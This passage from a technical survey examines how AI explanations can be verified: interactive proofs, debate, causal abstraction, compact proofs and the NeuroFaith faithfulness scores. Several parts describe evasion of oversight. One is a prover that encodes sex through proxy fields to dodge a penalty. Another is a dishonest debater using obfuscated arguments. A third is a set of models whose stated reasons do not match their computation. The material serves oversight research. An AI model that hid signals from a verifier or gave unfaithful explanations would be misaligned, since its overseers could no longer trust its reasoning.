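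Both error rates are therefore 1/7. If κ were 1, the formula would wrongly guarantee 71% precision. The true value of κ is 6, which lowers the guarantee to 36%. This guarantee is correct but useless, because a coin toss would be right half the time.

Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. It can't exceed the number of possible features in one input, but for single words in a 100-word review, that means κ could still be as high as 100. Even with α = 1, the soundness error would then have to be as low as 0.0005 to guarantee 90% precision in the example above. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that Merlin would find it hard to exploit a large κ. The theorem also assumes two classes, with one correct class for each input.

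They tested the method on census records by training a classifier to accept only men. They first removed marital status and relationship from the data because Merlin could use those fields to reveal sex. Merlin could show Arthur one field of each record and was penalized for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin learned to signal sex by showing "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When they required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing the sex field. A larger penalty made Merlin hide that field again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the classifier no longer discriminated.

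They also compared the bound with measured precision on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 2 and 4, assuming that κ and α were modest constants. The bound was always below the measured precision. It was close when Merlin could show many pixels and much too low when Merlin could show only a few. Neither experiment used language, and Merlin's explanations were always selected parts of the input, so the theorem doesn't directly cover explanations in a model's own words.

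### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to prove its answers to a verifier that people wrote by hand and proved sound. After the model answers, the verifier asks it a fixed number of questions, then accepts or rejects the answer. If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's answers, at least a share β − s of all its answers are correct, where s is the verifier's soundness error.

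A benchmark score of 90% measures average accuracy, but a user of a self-proving model can also check a particular answer by running the verifier on it. The verifier rejects a wrong answer with probability at least 1 − s, however badly the model's training went.

Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, it is enough to show that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The equation means that any number dividing both 84 and 30 also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A program can check this proof immediately, and no false answer can pass. A third-party summary, Papernotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, reports that the checker accepted 96% of the answers from a model trained on annotated proofs.

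One way to train the model is transcript learning, in which it imitates conversations that the verifier accepted. The other is reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, in which it earns a reward when the verifier accepts its answer. Reinforcement learning can't begin until some attempts succeed, so transcript learning is a natural first stage.

Amit and colleagues prove that, on average, transcript learning produces a model that proves a fraction 1 − ε of its answers. The number of examples needed grows as C²/ε², where C is the maximum number of tokens in the model's side of the conversation. Halving the failure rate ε therefore takes about four times as many examples.

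The proof assumes that some setting of the weights, within a size limit, achieves 1 − ε/2, and that small changes in the weights have limited effects on the output. It also assumes that the probability of reproducing the accepted conversations is a concave function of the weights, so training can't get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. Real neural networks generally don't satisfy this last condition. If training fails, the model will prove fewer answers, but the verifier will still be sound.

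A hand-written verifier needs an exact definition of a correct answer. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies how to learn a verifier from examples of correct reasoning instead. Its algorithm accepts a chain of thought only if every candidate verifier that fits the examples accepts it. If a correct verifier is among the candidates, the algorithm never accepts faulty reasoning. However, the number of examples it needs to accept most correct reasoning grows in proportion to the number of candidates. A family of verifiers with 100 on-off settings has 2 to the power 100 candidates, so learning anything like a neural network this way would take too many examples to be practical.

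### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They proved that if both models argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes". The debater states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point, and its opponent picks the half it believes is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. If the claim is false, at least one half contains an error in each round, so an opponent that can find the error will win.

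*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains why an opponent may be unable to find the false claim in a dishonest argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that this is false. The dishonest debater then divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these ten claims must be false, but finding out which means factoring the number, which neither debater can do. Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in debate experiments.

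In a prover-estimator debate, the prover divides its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the error. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on the chosen subclaim until a human judges the last one.

In the prime example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor and also output the statement that exactly one range contains a factor. If the prover bets at random that one of these probabilities is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so the obfuscated argument no longer helps it.

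The estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover by slightly doubting every step of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that honest arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If 40 of 60 studies show that a drug works, a quarter of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, as it would be for 400 of 600 studies.

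With d levels of subclaims, the theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is an error that a larger estimator can reduce.

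Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true claim but doesn't help a dishonest prover. The original paper defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrects the theorem.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover that is always right gets at least 0.0039 in expectation. One that is right 60% of the time gets at most 0.0023 + η, so η has to be below about 0.0016 to separate them. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is then at least about 400,000. It also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The estimator's effort could plausibly be comparable to the prover's, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, only when q is very small.

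The theorem also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The construction in the proof needs access to the correct answers, which can take exponential time to compute. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether a faster construction is possible.

Debate in general has some experimental support. Zhang and colleagues review experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate when two models debated than when one model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. These experiments came before the prover-estimator protocol, so they don't test its theorem.

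### A sound argument can be unfaithful

Suppose a model guesses that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, perhaps because 6 was a common answer in its training data. It then finds the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6 and gives this as its reason. The proof is valid and doesn't mislead anyone about the answer, but it is an unfaithful explanation because the model didn't reach the answer that way. If the model had said it guessed, its explanation would have been faithful but wouldn't have proved the answer.

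*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) separates finding an answer from justifying it. A solver model answers a mathematics question, and a translator model rewrites the solution so that a smaller model can check it. During training, the translator also writes convincing arguments for wrong answers so that the checker learns to reject them. Kim and Lee call the translator faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, which it did in 99.8% of test cases. The translator can meet this standard with reasoning that the solver never used.

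With separate models for solving and translating, accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. A single model trained to do both reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee prove that at equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the translator keeps the solver's answers and the checker accepts exactly the correct ones. But a checker that ignored the written argument and solved every problem itself would also satisfy the theorem. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

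The evidence in a debate can also be a code, even when the judge always reaches the correct verdict. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with two classes of number pairs. The first class contains (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and so on, and the second contains (3,2), (5,4), (7,6) and so on. Except for the numbers at the ends, each number appears once in each class, so seeing one number doesn't reveal the class.

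Suppose the pair is (3,4). Merlin always shows the smaller number, here the 3, which also appears in (3,2). Arthur picks the pair with the larger total among those that fit everything shown, so it correctly chooses (3,4). If Morgana shows the 4, that only confirms the choice. Arthur is always right, although Merlin's evidence doesn't indicate the class without the code.

The prover-estimator theorems concern whether answers are correct. AISI's list of open problems includes proving a related theorem about honesty, which would show that a debate returns the model's best guess when nobody can be certain. Even with that theorem, the reasons given for an honest answer could still be unfaithful.

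A verifier can't check a claim about the computation itself, such as "I reached Sweden by identifying Bergman", just by exchanging messages with the model. A model that took the shortcut could give exactly the same replies, so a verifier that accepted the true claim would also accept the false one. The verifier therefore also needs access to the model's weights or activations. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) identifies combining interactive proofs with this kind of access as a promising direction for future work.

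## Proving that a simpler algorithm describes the network

A researcher with access to a model's weights and activations can treat the claim "the model identifies the director, then the director's country" as a small algorithm and test whether the network implements it. Causal abstraction defines exactly what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose it as a general account of when a system, such as a brain or a neural network, implements a computation.

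The network, L, and the algorithm, H, are both causal models: sets of variables, each with a rule for computing it from others. The network's variables are its activations. An intervention i overrides some of the rules, for example by forcing an activation to a chosen value, and Run(L_i) is the set of values that all the variables then take. To compare the two models, a researcher needs a translation with two parts. One part, τ, converts states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, ω, converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

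τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this condition does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of activations and a map from the group's values to the variable's values. The groups cannot overlap, but some activations may belong to none.

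### A network that computes XOR

The function XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden neurons, borrowed from a larger example by Geiger and colleagues, are enough to compute it:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
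| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plausible algorithm for this network has two intermediate variables, P and Q. P is true when only x₁ is 1, Q is true when only x₂ is 1, and the answer is "P or Q". The map from activations to variables sets P to true when h₁ > 0, Q to true when h₂ > 0, and the answer to "yes" when y > 0.

An interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, tests this algorithm. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (0,0), but replaces h₁ with the value it takes on a source input, (1,0). This changes h₁ from 0 to 1, so y also changes from 0 to 1. The matching intervention in the algorithm sets P to true, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes", so the network and the algorithm agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which they agree, and for h₁ it is 16 out of 16.

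The test can also reject an algorithm. Suppose someone claims that h₁ stores x₁, and that the network then checks whether this stored value differs from x₂. With base (0,0) and source (1,1), the algorithm replaces the stored 0 with a 1 and answers "yes". But h₁ is 0 for both inputs, so the swap doesn't change the network's answer, which is still "no". The algorithm agrees with the network on only nine of the 16 pairs.

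Even perfect accuracy doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. P and Q are never both true on an ordinary run, so "P or Q" and "exactly one of P and Q" always give the same answer there. A researcher can make both true by using (0,1) as the base and taking h₁ from (1,0), which gives y = 2. The network computes "P or Q" if any y above 0 means "yes", and "exactly one of P and Q" if only y = 1 does. Ordinary outputs are always 0 or 1, so they fit both readings, and each algorithm passes all 16 tests under its own reading.

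### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a slightly larger XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, and searched it for explanations in two ways that mirror how researchers study larger models.

In one search, Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then worked through each of these circuits layer by layer, listing the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with each neuron's activations. This gave an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

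The other search began with algorithms. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR, tried to match their intermediate steps to every possible group of neurons, and kept the mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159, including some for each algorithm. In another network of the same size, they tried all 56 XOR formulas that use AND, OR and NOT and are at most three steps deep, and four had perfect mappings.

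Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

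The problem is smaller than the totals suggest, because many of the explanations barely differ. In one circuit with 24 interpretations, the first two assign the same gates to every neuron except the output. If A and B are the two neurons feeding the output, one interpretation treats the output as "not A" and the other as "B and not A". These differ only when A and B are both off, which never happens for any of the four possible inputs. Similarly, "P or Q" and "exactly one of P and Q" are indistinguishable if P and Q are never both true.

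Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network might compute XOR twice, in separate groups of neurons. Each explanation would then be correct unless it was presented as complete. If a circuit works alone, that part of the network can perform the computation, but the full network may do something else as well.

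These toy networks also have only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are few ways to tell explanations apart. To test whether the problem persists with richer data, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a working circuit for the full network.

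More than one circuit may explain a behaviour, although researchers often write about "the circuit" for it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter for predicting or controlling the model, since several explanations can be equally good for that. It does matter for strict faithfulness, because if two explanations really conflict, at least one misdescribes the computation.

A researcher can choose interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. If a swap from *La Strada* changes the *Persona* answer to "Italy", the model may be using the director or something else, such as the film's language. Bergman's *The Serpent's Egg* is mostly in English, so if the answer stays "Sweden" after a swap from that film, that would be evidence against the language explanation. Such tests can rule out particular rivals, but not ones that nobody has thought of.

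Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its activations at each layer also closely match the model's. They argue that a model has a single ideal explanation, which this standard is meant to identify. "P or Q" doesn't meet the standard without the map, because it predicts no activations. With the map, it predicts that h₁ is positive but not that it equals 1. Requiring exact activations would rule out more rival explanations, but the explanation would then have to include most of the detail that people want it to leave out.

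### With a free choice of map, almost any algorithm fits

Each hidden neuron in the XOR network represents one variable. Language models usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, φ, a reversible function that converts the hidden state to new coordinates. They apply φ to the base and source states, replace the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's, and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network's answers after these replacements match the algorithm's.

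Most researchers allow φ only to rotate the space, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test meaningless. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
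- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
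- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps between values that come from real inputs, which are the ones researchers normally use.

The theorem applies even to algorithms that no one would expect a language model to use. Suppose an algorithm checks whether a film's title begins with P and stores the result. It then answers with the director's country if the stored result is right and "Denmark" if it is wrong. On an ordinary run the stored result is always right, so the algorithm solves the task. If a researcher replaces the stored result in a run on *Persona* with the one from *La Strada*, the algorithm should answer "Denmark". According to the theorem, some φ makes the model pass every test of this algorithm.

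The proof constructs φ in two steps, starting with the hidden states that real inputs produce. There are countably many of these states, but a coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can map the states so that no two share a value on any coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, including whether the title begins with P.

The second step deals with the swaps. When a researcher swaps a coordinate from *La Strada* into *Persona*, the result is a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. The conversion back to hidden states can therefore be defined to send this combination to an unused state from which the network outputs "Denmark". The third assumption ensures that such states exist, and there are uncountably many, so there are enough for every swap. Repeating this for each layer completes the proof.

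All the logic of the absurd algorithm is in φ. The network contributes only a unique label for each input and a way to produce each answer. Geiger and colleagues describe an older version of this worry in philosophy, where "triviality arguments" convinced many people that mapping a system's physical states to computational ones is not enough to show that the system implements a computation.

The proof relies on unlimited precision, which real computers don't have. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a single coordinate can't label every possible text. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could.

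### Aligning an algorithm with untrained models

They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm stores only whether the two names appear in the same order the second time as the first, and uses this to choose a name. They tried to align this algorithm with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, using neural networks of different sizes as φ.

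With a flexible φ, the alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. It also worked, though less accurately, for the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. These cases violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem doesn't apply.

The largest model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect accuracy before and after that step. A linear φ approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. This suggests that the linear map was detecting something the model had learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally.

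Flexible maps didn't always succeed. In a task about whether pairs of vectors were equal, one algorithm stored the whole first vector. Interchange intervention accuracy for this algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even though the hidden states seemed to contain the information. Sutter and colleagues think their φ was too small for this algorithm.

### Three replies

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear functions. The proof's construction then fails, because a linear φ can't assign an arbitrary hidden state to every new combination. But the restriction makes sense only if the model stores the variable linearly, and there is growing evidence that models store some concepts in other ways. For example, research has found that language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix.

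Linear maps can also mislead when the model does use linear directions. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a model that chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. They then consider a φ with a coordinate that runs diagonally between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb.

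Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", while the verb direction is −1 for both, because both are singular. Replacing the man's position on the diagonal with the woman's moves the hidden state by 3 along each of the two directions. The gender neuron goes to 0, which has no effect, but the verb direction goes from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are". The test wrongly suggests that changing the subject's gender makes the verb plural. The two subjects differ on the diagonal only because of the gender neuron, and the replacement changes the verb only because it also moves the hidden state along the verb direction, a connection the model itself never makes.

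*Parasite Features* calls the result a parasite feature, and reports that distributed alignment search finds such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. These experiments used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. The same problem could affect the *Persona* explanation. A map might read the director from one direction and change the country by shifting the activations along another, even if the model uses the shortcut from film to country.

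Another reply is to require φ to work on new kinds of input too. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. A map fitted only to particular names would fail in this way. It is also useful to test the same φ on a network with random weights, since a high score there can't reflect anything the network has learned.

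These checks are worth making, but they don't rule out parasite features. In the example, the added neuron records gender for every subject, so the diagonal coordinate would work just as well on nouns that weren't used to train φ. A researcher would have to show that the model itself connects the two directions, for example by changing the gender neuron alone and finding that the verb changes.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models use equivalent algorithms, without naming the algorithms. They define two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they create variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether a variant's hidden states are more similar to those of the model it came from or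 to those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, the variant should be more similar to each model about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always more similar to the model it came from, the score is 0.

They first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. The transformers had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method also detected broader similarities.

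On the task with two names, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored an average of 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 within GPT-2 and 0.92 within Pythia. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one with an equivalent algorithm.

The method can't identify the shared algorithm. Two models that both take the shortcut from film to country should get a high score, just like two that both go through the director. To test an explanation, a researcher would need a reference model already known to work as the explanation describes. The method also depends on correctly identifying which components don't matter, and Méloux and colleagues show that this question can have many answers.

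### Explanations that shorten a proof

Researchers can also use an explanation to prove something about a network's behaviour. The simplest way to prove that a network is at least 95% accurate is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that many inputs don't need separate checks.

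Suppose a network uses 20 copies of the XOR network to compare 20 pairs of bits, adds up their outputs, and reports a mismatch if the total is above 0.5. There are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. But if the weights show that each pair affects only its own copy, the proof needs just four cases for each pair, or 80 in all. The total is then the number of mismatched pairs, so it is above 0.5 exactly when at least one pair differs.

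A trained network is unlikely to be so tidy. Suppose each pair also shifts the total by an unexplained amount, up to 0.02 in either direction. The shifts can add up to 0.4, which is too small to change any answer, so the proof still works. If each shift can be as large as 0.03, they can add up to 0.6, and the proof no longer covers inputs with no mismatches. If such inputs make up half of the test inputs, the guaranteed accuracy drops from 100% to 50% or less.

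The network might still be right every time, because the shifts could cancel out. Proving this would require examining the shifts in more detail, which would make the proof longer. There is therefore a trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. A better explanation improves the trade-off by accounting for more of the network's behaviour in a few steps.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers with one attention layer to find the largest number in a short list. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 training runs.

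For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, checking every input means running the model on 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. According to the explanation, these models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof based on this explanation can consider three numbers at a time, such as the largest number, the last one in the list and a competing number, and assume the worst case for the rest. That leaves about 262,000 combinations to check.

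Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which these errors all add together, and later steps can amplify them. If each layer doubles the error it receives and adds up to 0.01 of its own, the bound on the error is 0.15 after four layers but more than 10 after ten. This is a serious problem for large language models, which have dozens of layers.

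Later work by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied compact proofs to networks that had learned a mathematical operation, such as combining two ways of reordering five objects. Their explanation gave useful accuracy bounds for many of the networks, while earlier explanations of such networks did not. But these networks are also tiny, and the task has an exact definition. To use the method on a question such as where a film's director came from, someone would first have to define every valid input and its correct answer.

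Compact proofs have an advantage over alignment tests because a proof has to include everything it relies on. The map in Sutter and colleagues' theorem assigns a separate label to every hidden state, so a proof that used it would be about as long as one that checked every input. A proof also verifies each property of the weights that it uses, such as that each pair of bits affects only its own copy, so that part of the explanation is true of the network. But the theorem that a compact proof establishes is still about accuracy, and a different explanation could support another short proof.

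Similar reasoning can certify a circuit. Suppose that in the original XOR network, x₁ can be any real number within 0.1 of 1, and x₂ any real number within 0.1 of 0. Then x₁ − x₂ is between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₂ is always 0, and the circuit without h₂ gives exactly the same output as the full network. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs, but not those near (0,1), where h₂ is needed.

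When a proof over a whole region is too difficult, random testing can give a weaker guarantee. If a circuit agrees with the full network on all 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, a researcher can be 95% confident that it disagrees on less than 0.1% of inputs from the same source. But the researcher has to choose the circuit before the test, because someone who tries thousands of circuits may find one that passes by luck.

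### How hard it is to find and check a circuit

The number of possible circuits roughly doubles with each additional component, so nobody can try them all in a large model. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a cleverer method could find circuits without trying them all. They showed that many versions of this problem are intractable for multi-layer perceptrons, which are simpler networks than transformers. This means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false.

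A researcher can check a circuit on one input by running it, but checking that it matches the network on every input is hard. A network of modest size can represent any logical formula, answering "yes" when its inputs make the formula true. A circuit that always answers "no" matches this network only if no inputs make the formula true, and deciding whether that is so is a classic intractable problem.

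Finding the smallest circuit that works is hard even for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues also show that many such problems remain intractable even when features such as the size of the circuit are kept small, or when an approximate answer is good enough.

Some less ambitious problems are tractable, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works but contains at least one component that it can't do without. A researcher can put the components in any order and imagine deleting them one by one. The full network works and the empty circuit doesn't, so some deletion must break a working circuit. The researcher can find such a deletion by testing the circuit at the halfway point, then repeating this on whichever half starts with a working circuit and ends with a broken one. For a network with a million components, this takes about 20 tests. But the circuit just before that deletion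 can still contain many components that do nothing useful.

These worst-case hardness results rule out a fast method that works for every network, but trained networks may have structure that makes them easier to analyze than networks built to encode difficult logical formulas. Computer programs routinely solve very large logic problems from industry, even though the general problem is intractable. But nobody has shown that language models are easy in this way. When a search method finds a circuit in a language model, a researcher can test how well the circuit works on a sample of inputs, but usually can't tell whether a much smaller one would work just as well.

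## Comparing stated reasons with hidden states

Finding the whole circuit behind an answer is hard, but an explanation narrows the search by naming particular things to look for. If a model says it reached "Sweden" through Ingmar Bergman, a researcher can look for Bergman in the hidden states and leave the rest of the computation alone. NeuroFaith, which Bhan and colleagues released in June 2025 and revised heavily in January 2026, turns this idea into a score:

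1. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, picks out the concepts that the explanation cites.
2. A researcher tests each concept in a chosen set of hidden states.
3. The score is the share of concepts that pass.

Bhan and colleagues call the chosen hidden states a circuit, by which they mean only a list of layers and token positions. They don't show that these states can produce the answer on their own. They describe the method as a comparison with neural activity, but it uses whole hidden-state vectors, not single neurons.

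The models write every explanation after the answer, so NeuroFaith tests only whether the explanation matches the internal computation. Researchers read the hidden states in one version and change them in the other.

### Reading the intermediate step

The reading version applies to two-hop questions. To complete "The father of the spouse of Carol Chomsky is" in two steps, a model has to identify her husband, Noam Chomsky, and then his father. The explanation should name one intermediate person, so it scores either 0 or 1.

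Bhan and colleagues look for this person with Patchscopes, a method for turning hidden states into words. They take the hidden state at the last token of "Carol Chomsky" and substitute it for a placeholder in the prompt "What is the following? Answer briefly" in a second run of the same model. They do this for seven neighbouring layers and insert each state at two depths, which gives 14 short descriptions. The explanation passes if at least one description mentions the person named in the explanation.

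One model correctly answered "William Chomsky" but explained that Carol's husband was Morris Halle. Several of the descriptions mentioned Noam Chomsky and none mentioned Halle, so the explanation scored 0.

The tests covered Mistral-7B and three sizes of Gemma-2, an open-weight model family from Google. The questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The main sample had 1,500 correct and 1,500 incorrect answers.

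| Model | Faithful, correct answers | Faithful, wrong answers | Correct answers: "explainer parrot" | Correct answers: apparent shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.4% | 57.6% | 17.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 55.0% | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 68.8% | 60.2% | 15.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.1% | 32.6% | 19.3% | 20.6% |

In an "explainer parrot" case, the explanation names the right intermediate entity, but none of the descriptions mentions it. For example, one model answered "Germany" and correctly cited Wim Wenders, whose name appeared in no description. In an "apparent shortcut" case, the explanation names the wrong entity, and the descriptions mention neither that entity nor the right one. The Mistral figure for correct answers is the sum of the detailed categories. The main results give 51.1%, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

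Faithfulness on correct answers rises with size in the Gemma models. Unusually, the smallest model's explanations are 9 points more faithful when its answer is wrong, a gap too large to be sampling noise. In 41.6% of its wrong answers, the explanation names the right intermediate entity and a description confirms it. The model seems to complete the first step and fail at the second, and an explanation that accurately describes this failure counts as faithful. The larger Gemma models fail this way about as often, but fewer of their correct answers look like shortcuts.

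The gap for Mistral-7B is much larger and in the other direction. In 46.5% of its wrong answers, the explanation named the wrong entity, and the descriptions contained neither that entity nor the right one.

### How stable the scores are

The step that extracts the named entity seems reliable. When Bhan and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with Phi-4, the Gemma scores changed by little more than one percentage point.

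Other choices affect the results far more. In the June 2025 version, 25.2% of Gemma-2-2B's explanations of correct answers and 29.2% of Gemma-2-9B's were faithful. Both figures roughly doubled in the revision, with the same models, token position and layers. For the revision, the researchers replaced the decoding method Selfie with a similar one called Patchscopes, reworded the request for an explanation, and removed questions with subjective or ambiguous answers. The published results don't show how much each change contributed.

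The score also depends on the questions. On Socrates, a dataset from a study of whether models can do such reasoning without shortcuts, Gemma-2-27B scored 27.3% for correct answers and 7.6% for wrong ones. The model answered only 3.4% of these questions correctly, so the 27.3% may rest on few cases. Still, a figure such as 68.8% depends on the model, the decoder and the set of questions, so it shouldn't be quoted as a property of the model alone.

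### Present in the hidden state, but perhaps unused

The Chomsky example also shows why decoding is weak evidence about reasoning. Noam Chomsky is by far the best-known person with that surname, so a hidden state at "Carol Chomsky" might suggest him even if the model never worked out whom Carol married. The second run could also add a name that the hidden state doesn't contain. If a state represents only the film *Persona*, a model asked to describe it might still write "a film by Ingmar Bergman".

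One control would be to decode the same name in a question that doesn't depend on who her husband is, such as "The profession of Carol Chomsky is". If the descriptions mention Noam just as often, they reflect a general association. Even if they mention him less often, a researcher would have to replace the representation of Noam with another person's and see whether the answer changes.

A failure to find the entity is inconclusive as well. The model could represent it at another token or layer, or in a form that Patchscopes doesn't decode into words. Some explanations classed as explainer parrots may therefore be accurate. Decoding more layers would find more of these accurate explanations, but it would also give every explanation more chances to pass by luck, because one match is enough.

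Bhan and colleagues checked the scores against the models' behaviour. In one test, they took questions that a model had answered wrongly and added the correct first step, such as "The movie maker that directed Persona is Ingmar Bergman". The added step should help more when the explanation had named the wrong director than when it had named the right one. This difference should be larger among explanations that NeuroFaith classifies as faithful, because those should locate the error better.

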